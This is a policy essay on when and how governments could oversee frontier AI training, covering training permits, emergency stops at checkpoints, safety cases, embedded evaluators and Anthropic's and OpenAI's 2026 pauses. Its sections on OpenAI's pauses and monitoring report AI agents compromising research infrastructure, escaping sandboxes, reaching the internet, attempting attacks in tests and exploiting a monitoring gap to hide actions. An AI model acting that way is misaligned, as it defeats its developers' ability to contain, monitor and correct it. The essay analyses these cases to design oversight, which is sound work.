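On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had held back a training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He gives some weight to whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

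Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted it. He will extend the delay if progress by January doesn't satisfy him. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

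The delay is a useful precedent for a regulator because Anthropic did not need to know what the next model could do to decide that its defences should be better before the weights existed.

Outsiders cannot verify the delay, however. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the company did postpone something. Under a permit system, someone outside the company would have the planned date on file and would judge whether the work was ready.

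Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

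If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days in which the newest model can help build the next one, and a 90-day wait leaves 30. The developer can still use its older models during the wait.

A waiting period requires no forecasting, only a date and some way to detect cheating, so it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones. Someone must also separate research on capabilities from research on safety, though the two often use the same experiments. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself. An agency with the power to extend the wait would need to make it for every developer.

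### Whether Amodei's proposals reach the start of training

Amodei's proposals would give the state some power over training, but probably wouldn't require developers to get a licence to train. WPXI quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* says regulators would have this power. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, lists a further power to block internal training because of unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that developers would also have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally.

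In these accounts, the developer must assess the risks and the state may block the training run, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer before starting. This stop power with a risk assessment falls somewhere between the second and third of Belfield's steps. It could work almost like a licence if developers had to submit the assessment a fixed number of days before starting, but if they could submit it on the morning they start, the state would have to stop a run already under way.

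The wording about thresholds also leaves unclear whether the state has any authority before pretraining, since a model that doesn't exist has not reached any threshold. The regulator could refuse a first run if it may act on a predicted ability. If it needs a measured one, it could not act until a checkpoint, or until the developer wants to continue training a model already past the threshold. A statute based on the principle would have to specify either "has reached" or "is likely to reach".

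This is a considerable change from what Anthropic wanted earlier in the year. In June, Amodei asked for a government power to "block or deter deployment", according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The draft bill the company circulated in October also focused on existing models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, explains that the bill would cover only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a danger imminent would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then go to court.

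Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the ideas in Amodei's first essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether or how to turn them into policy language. His statement appears in thezvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The October draft would need substantial changes to match the November essay, beginning with the clause that stops other agencies from suspending development.

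### Bills before Congress

The Sanders–Casar bill applies most directly to the start of training. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is operating and has established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly the government could create the agency and hire people who understand frontier training. Companies that evaded the pause could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk says the bill was introduced on 3 September, but two weeks later WLRN still listed it as announced and not formally introduced.

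The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The bill's emergency power covers development, but it would rarely help before a run because it requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the harm from a model that nobody has started to train is usually months away. The bill's powers to make rules may matter more at this point. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock calls these powers very strong and contrasts them with Anthropic's draft, which has almost none. A rule that required certain security measures before a large run would give the state a say over the start of training, without a permit for each model.

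The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced AI systems to maintain ways to suspend those systems or shut them down. That would make a stop order easier to carry out, but developers still wouldn't need permission to start training.

A drafter should also compare two Senate bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill in September. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS) reports that Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the other, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

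A full licence is unlikely to pass soon. President Trump opposes binding regulation, and Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a licence, it would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for measures that are already popular in both parties. One of his examples is a law that would set a condition on starting training, by requiring companies to stop the theft of model weights before they train more powerful models.

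### Why conditions need less foresight than refusals

Opponents of a permit can fairly object that forecasts of dangerous abilities are too weak to justify refusing a training run, but the forecasts may still be good enough to justify placing a condition on it.

Take a run that is worth 9 to society if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, later tests miss it one time in five, and its release then does 300 of harm, which makes an expected loss of 60. With p as the chance that the model is dangerous, the run is worth

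9(1 − p) − 60p = 9 − 69p

so the state should refuse it if p is above about 13 per cent. Now suppose that better protection of the weights costs 1 and reduces the chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent, and that the theft of a dangerous model also does 300 of harm. If the run goes ahead, the protection is worth

0.15 × 300p − 1 = 45p − 1

which is positive once p is above about 2.2 per cent. A forecaster who can say only that p is somewhere between 3 and 30 per cent can't tell the regulator whether to refuse the run, which could be worth anything from 6.9 to −11.7. The same forecaster can tell it to require the protection, which is worth having anywhere in that range.

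This reply does not work if no known safeguard would be adequate for the model the developer might produce. The regulator then has to refuse the run based on a weak forecast or allow a run it cannot make safe. It could also approve only the first part, say a third of the planned compute, and look at the results before approving more, but that later approval would be a checkpoint decision.

The filing may also be dishonest. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on the November essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, alongside the safety policy it uses in practice. He sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer. The conditions hardest to game are those an inspector can test, such as whether a hired team can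 copy a file of weights, because faking the result of such a test is much harder than writing a reassuring paragraph about risk culture.

### Who reviews the filing, and how quickly

*Certified Safe* gives the decision to a regulator. Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. The choice of reviewer matters because the field is small. A Hot Air article argues that the organisations most likely to do the work have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, its founders and its investors, so a law relying on them would give the company influence over its competitors. The article is polemical and treats shared connections as control, but a regulator should still require reviewers to disclose such ties and exclude those with a stake in the result.

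Anthropic's October draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings, CNA reports. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a financial reason to please the developer. For a permit, it would be safer if the regulator chose the reviewer and charged the developer a fee.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a broader objection, relayed by Freedom Bunker. He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules written for companies with many lawyers let incumbents shut everyone else out. A high threshold answers part of this, because small companies would never have to file. But a growing company would first face the full procedure just as it became a serious competitor, and with fewer lawyers than the incumbents. The regulator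 could help by publishing past authorizations, with the secrets removed, and by advising first-time applicants before they file.

If waiting for a permit left 100,000 chips idle for 60 days, the delay would cost about $288 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer could avoid most of that cost by applying while the chips were busy with other work. It would then have to settle its training plan two months early, though, and researchers often change a plan in the last weeks before training. The permit should therefore allow changes within stated limits, and the regulator should review larger changes quickly.

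Legislators also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. *Certified Safe* notes that the American drug law of 1938 gave officials only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. An understaffed agency will let training runs through unexamined if silence counts as approval, and can halt an industry by doing nothing if silence counts as refusal. For frontier training, a better default would be approval under a standard set of strict conditions.

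Unequal delays would probably do more damage than long ones. Amodei calls his own six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An agency that took 60 days to decide one company's application and 120 to decide another's could reverse their order in the market. Companies have some reason to fear this. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, before the export controls interrupted access to its models in June. Bullock prefers the stronger FRONTIER Act but accepts that someone who distrusted the executive branch might want to narrow the powers that a president could most easily use against a disfavoured company. Equal deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not remove it.

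In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see the risk of misuse as a reason to prefer incentives. They would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers passed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing development would outweigh the drawbacks. An incentive leaves the final decision with the developer, so it works only if it is worth more to the company than the training run it gives up. Few governments could offer more than the expected profits from a leading model.

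### Training in another country

Requiring a permit might drive training abroad, either because American companies move their runs or because foreign rivals continue training without a permit. Congress can more easily prevent the first by applying the requirement to the company instead of the site, so that an American developer needs permission wherever it trains. It can also make a valid training permit a condition of selling a new model in the United States, which would give foreign developers a reason to apply.

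Foreign rivals pose a harder problem. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. A single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a delay before every new model would soon use up the rest, unless the developer could file early enough to lose no time. The Sanders–Casar bill would address this with export controls and international agreements. A treaty could cap the compute in a training run, and inspectors could verify the cap by tracking chips, but none exists, so an American permit system would have to work without one for some time.

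The lead also depends on whether anyone can steal the model's weights. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. A six-week delay would use up about a sixth of a nine-month lead, while theft of the newest weights could erase all of it. Spending the six weeks on security therefore protects the lead, on average, if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points. The threshold is 25 points for a six-month lead and 12.5 for a twelve-month lead. Reductions that large would be hard to achieve in six weeks, but the calculation leaves out any harm the thief might do with the model.

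### Constitutional limits in the United States

The federal government would need a clear statute to require training permits. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to show clear authorization from Congress before they decide questions of vast economic and political significance. Whether a developer may train a frontier model would very likely be such a question, so a president who based a licensing scheme on an old law written for something else would risk having it struck down in court.

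Developers would probably also invoke the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, and American courts are hostile to rules that require speakers to get permission first. The government could reply that it is regulating an industrial process and the security of a dangerous product. That argument is strong for conditions about locks, networks and monitoring, but weaker for conditions that forbid training on certain texts or dictate which opinions a model may express. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that officials who license speech must decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. If a court applied the same test to training permits, a permit system with a short deadline for the government's decision and fast judicial review would be more likely to survive.

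Inspections raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Bullock thinks the provision on evaluators' access in Anthropic's October draft has Fourth Amendment problems, and an inspection before training would need similar access. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, but it let them obtain one without evidence of a specific violation. Congress could include the same warrant procedure in a law on AI training.

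Hearings, warrants and appeals take time, and the delay could make an emergency order useless against agents that will reach another company's computers within hours. The decision to start training is less urgent because no model is running, and a developer that files early can go through the same steps while its chips do other work.

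## Deciding at checkpoints during training

If a model leaves its sandbox during training, or tries to, someone may have to decide within minutes whether to stop the run. Whoever decides whether to resume a paused run, or to move a model to its next round of training, has days or weeks to think. A law that gives both decisions to the same person or body will probably assign one of them badly, because an emergency stop needs speed and a restart needs independent judgement.

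### Emergency stops and slower decisions

In August 2026, OpenAI described its procedure for emergency stops. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitors.

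This procedure sensibly stops the run when there is doubt. Suppose again that a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour. An hour's stop costs $200,000, and an 11-day stop costs about $53 million if the chips sit idle. If continuing might cause $1 billion of damage that a stop would prevent, an hour's stop is worthwhile once the chance of that damage exceeds 0.02 per cent, but an 11-day stop only once it exceeds about 5 per cent. The staff on duty can therefore stop the run briefly on a slight suspicion, but a long stop needs better evidence and a decision by more senior people.

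OpenAI's leadership makes the company's slower decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. In its November account of the safety reviews between stages, OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so neither body necessarily examines every determination.

### OpenAI's stops and restarts in 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back several kinds of work between July and October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the first stop began on 20 July, when the company found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and responded by shutting down the container service it used for training.

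| What stopped | When | Reason for stopping | Reason for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | From 20 July, restored in stages | The Hugging Face break-in | Each workload met new controls |
| RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
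| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Repairs after mock attacks, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

OpenAI's reasons for holding and restarting its largest run do not quite match. On 18 August, it said it would use smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding. When it announced the restart on 1 September, it cited the new requirements for the training environment. It also published Astra's results on the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the July break-in. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of these tests. But the held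 run was for future versions of Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld a few weeks later, did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests.

OpenAI gave better evidence for the October restart because it had tried to break the defences on which the restart depended. In mock attacks on its research environments, AI agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's configuration mistakes. OpenAI repaired what they found. It saw no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A difficult route could still exist, and the next model may be better able to exploit it.

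Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve any of these restarts, and the public learned of the last two, in August and October, 4 and 22 days after they happened. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, did examine some of the company's defences in a pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

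Developers can stop a model without discarding it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to do more RL on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and build later models from it.

### Safety cases for a training run

On 29 September, during the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should have in writing before frontier RL training. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which Anthropic, following the UK AI Security Institute, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A full case could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, Anthropic would want it to conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to both development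 and deployment, and counts training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development.

For an RL run, the claim might be that training a particular model on listed tasks, with listed tools and up to a stated amount of compute, will not cause serious harm. OpenAI's guidelines suggest how to support it:

- **Alignment.** The developer removes tasks that reward cheating, penalises models that exploit their environment, and tracks whether the model recognises tests. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, since a model could learn to write reasoning that pleases them.
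- **Containment.** The developer attacks its own sandboxes and networks with checkpoints from frontier runs.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misconduct, and the developer stores transcripts where nobody can alter them.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the developer should be able to trace whatever a misaligned model produced for other models, such as training data or grades, so it can remove the effects. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

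Suppose a model attempts a serious breach in one run in 10, containment fails against one attempt in 10, and monitors miss one escape in 10. If the failures are independent, a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an undetected breach. But they may well be correlated, because a model skilled enough to escape is probably also better at hiding. If monitors miss half of the escapes, the chance rises to 1 in 200. The developer could not establish the lower figure by experience alone, because it would need about 3,000 comparable runs without a breach to show with 95 per cent confidence that breaches happen in fewer than one run in 1,000.

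Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call for a rethink of the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They start from the practice of safety-critical industries, where a safety case is a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That definition fits training badly because the model keeps changing. An aircraft's design is settled when engineers argue that it is safe, but a case written on the first day of an RL run may no longer describe the model by the thirtieth. A safety case for training should therefore include conditions for when it expires, such as a checkpoint performing better than forecast, the developer adding a tool, or containment failing.

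OpenAI similarly concedes, according to The Indian Express, that safety cases are "an aspirational north star" and that new abilities make it hard for them to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that listing known risks leaves out the unknown ones. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even when something prevents it. That seems right, and it would produce much more evidence. If containment stops nine attempts in 10, a developer that counts only escapes records just a tenth of the attempts.

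The guidelines also say that several senior managers, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the case, and that each can veto the run. If three people judged independently and each spotted 60 per cent of dangerous runs, at least one would veto about 94 per cent of them. If each also wrongly vetoed 10 per cent of safe runs, about 27 per cent of safe runs would stop. But three executives who read the same file and work for the same chief executive are hardly independent, so the extra reviewers could catch few additional dangerous runs. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, to avoid relying on one level of management.

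### What other policies require during training

METR found commitments to halt development in company policies, but Anthropic has since weakened its own. Axios reports that in February 2026 the company rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. Its policy now relies mainly on regular Risk Reports, which show its reasoning, but it does not have to delay a training run for them.

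Google DeepMind's policy sets alert thresholds, which are test results suggesting that a model may be close to a dangerous ability. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes the rule that corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan once a model reaches a threshold. The September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* also calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain capability levels, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The policy therefore requires a safety case for using a model, while OpenAI's guidelines would require one for putting a model through frontier RL training.

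The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on training. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must choose trigger points, such as amounts of compute, periods of time or stages of development, at which they will run lighter tests. They may proceed with development only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. Before the model goes on the market, they must complete a full assessment and send a report to the EU's AI Office. METR (2025) published a template for the framework that the code requires companies to write, with headings for independent external assessors, risk responsibility and readiness for serious incidents.

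Under the code, the company chooses the trigger points and judges whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model on the market, but it does not expressly allow the Commission to halt a training run. So in Europe too, the developer makes the checkpoint decision, although it may later have to explain its judgement to an official who can fine it.

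### Leaving the decision with the developer

Today, only the developer can stop a training run within minutes. It has the logs, the controls and the people who built the training environment, and OpenAI's record shows that a company will sometimes stop a run at considerable cost. In each case in 2026, though, OpenAI stopped after a breach or a worrying finding about a model it had already built, and when a company stops only after something has gone wrong, outsiders bear the first loss.

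Competition gives a developer reason to stop late and restart early. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Suppose that continuing would cost a developer 2 in expected damage, while pausing would cost it 5 if its rivals carry on and 1 if they pause as well. If q is the chance that they pause, it does better to stop when

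q + 5(1 − q) < 2

which means when q is above 75 per cent. Reliable information about rivals could therefore be enough to change its mind. But if carrying on while the others pause would win it a valuable lead, the information could have the opposite effect, and the developers would need a rule that binds them all.

Thezvi applied this reasoning to Anthropic after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. He argued that Anthropic had a clear lead with Claude Opus 5.5, so it could hold back its next large models until a rival caught up. He did not ask Anthropic to announce or promise this, because such a commitment between competitors would raise legal concerns.

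Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He asks for mandatory national requirements, with shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also describes a new alignment test that Astra had to pass before broader internal use. OpenAI wrote that test and decided what counted as a pass.

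Some internal changes would help even without a law. The September guidelines would make the managers who run training answerable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give those managers a personal reason to take alignment work seriously, but also a reason to play down incidents unless someone else counts them.

### A state inspector with power to stop

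A state inspector gains nothing from finishing a run early. But to use the power to stop a run well, the inspector must see the evidence in time and understand it. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 40-hour weeks after allowing for holidays and illness. Two such posts at each of five developers would require about 50 people. They would all need to understand frontier reinforcement learning, and most could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

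A law could reduce the burden by requiring the developer's system to page the inspector whenever it pages the developer's own teams. The inspector would then see the few events that matter most and could order a stop if the company hesitated. But an inspector who sees only those alerts would have the same blind spots as the company's monitoring, such as the one METR and Redwood found. The state would also need the right to plant test cases and check that the monitors catch them.

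Skilled inspectors are scarce partly because the science of testing is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to generalize test results beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system, and then to many agents together. Having the state employ inspectors would not solve either problem, so an inspector will often have to decide on evidence from which the developer could honestly draw the opposite conclusion.

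The state is better placed to decide on restarts, which happen slowly enough for outsiders to take part. It could require a developer to send the agency its reasons and evidence 72 hours before resuming a run, and the agency could extend the wait if it found a specific fault. In OpenAI's September case, officials could have used that time to ask what the mock attacks had found and whether anyone had checked the repairs.

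Such a rule could backfire if it applied to every pause. With 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, it would add $14.4 million to a stop that now costs $200,000, so staff would be much more reluctant to pause on a slight suspicion. The waiting period should apply only after a confirmed breach of containment or a comparable event, which the developer would have to report whether or not it had stopped the run. The developer then could not avoid the review by keeping the run going.

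### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

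Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. Faculty would therefore not meet the standard that a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory they assess.

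The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, which Zvi examines at length, are narrower.

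| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Agreed for each study; no access to Slack, and limits on whom they may talk to |
| Kept back | Customer data, privileged legal advice and, usually, model architecture | Material outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Differs by assessor; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
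| Power to stop a run | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's outside assessors still have worthwhile work to do. Apollo Research has six people testing four claims over four months: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case would have to include these claims, and an outsider will be checking them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures the company's monitors missed. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

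None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Zvi regards as an evaluator's main job. METR had also proposed a broader survey of misalignment than OpenAI accepted. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. Zvi reports that the stated reasons for the dismissals concerned sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not they were justified, he expects the dismissals to make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

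Team size is a problem at both companies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established process, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. By the calculation above, staffing one post around the clock would take five of the six, leaving one to design tests.

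Evaluators' main power is to publish, which works slowly, and Apollo's four months may be longer than the training run it is studying. A statute could let embedded evaluators impose a short hold, perhaps 48 hours, while the state decided whether to extend it. Drug trials have similar independent committees, which see results early and can recommend stopping. The hold would combine the evaluators' knowledge with the state's authority, since neither has both. But a company would be reluctant to invite evaluators who could stop its training, so the law would have to require it to admit them, and someone other than the company should choose and pay them.

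### OpenAI's proposal for successive thresholds

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate before crossing shared capability thresholds. This would settle some checkpoint decisions in advance, though the limits could change as safety techniques improved. A week earlier, Pachocki had asked for a standard that sets a first limit and the requirements developers must meet before exceeding it. Altman called Pachocki's essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

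At the first threshold, the proof would concern monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI chose this criterion because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki says one possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

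A developer could measure monitorability by planting known cases of misconduct and counting how many its monitors catch. Suppose they catch 98 per cent and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of honest tasks. If 100 of a million tasks involve real misconduct, the monitors would catch 98 and miss 2, but they would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. A standard would therefore have to limit false alarms too, or the staff who answer them would stop paying attention. The planted cases are also based on misconduct that people already know about, so a high score shows less about a model that has found a new way to hide its misconduct.

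Timing is also a problem, because perplexity falls during pretraining but monitorability depends heavily on how a model reasons and acts after RL. To prove that its next model will be monitorable, a developer would have to pause pretraining just short of the limit, put a copy of that checkpoint through RL, and test the result before continuing. This is feasible and would be more informative than a forecast from a much smaller model. It would add weeks to the run, but a company that asks for limits on its own progress would presumably accept the delay if its rivals had to do the same.

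OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be set. A threshold just beyond OpenAI's current models would constrain OpenAI first, while a much higher one would not constrain any developer for some time.

The proposal also doesn't specify who would judge whether a developer's proof meets the standards, though it acknowledges that interpreting them will take "some degree of judgment". If a developer judged its own proof, it would still be making the decision itself, as it does now. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could define the tests. But a body created by the leading developers would face the same doubts about its independence as evaluators they pay.

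The proposal also doesn't set a penalty. A fine works only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the developer gains by crossing a threshold early. If a few months' lead is worth $10 billion and cheating is detected half the time, the fine has to exceed $20 billion. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be 3 per cent of that, or $1.5 billion. A developer would probably fear losing the model's income much more than such a fine, so the most effective penalty for crossing a threshold without proof would be to bar the company from releasing the model.

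## Giving the state the decision to release

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced a developer to take a frontier model off the market, three days after its release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. American developers still decided for themselves what to train and when to continue, so the year was a fair test of the narrow arrangement in which the state intervenes only at release.

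### Mythos and the executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and withheld it from the public because hackers might misuse it. About 50 organisations got access through its Project Glasswing programme, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and operators of critical infrastructure. At the end of the month, the White House turned down Anthropic's plan to add about 70 more companies.

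Security was only one of the reasons the White House blocked wider access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government. Computing capacity has little to do with whether a model is safe, so this first intervention mixed safety with other concerns. It also kept Mythos from 70 companies that could have used it to find flaws in their own software.

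In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent legal standing. Its previous director lost the job after four days. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

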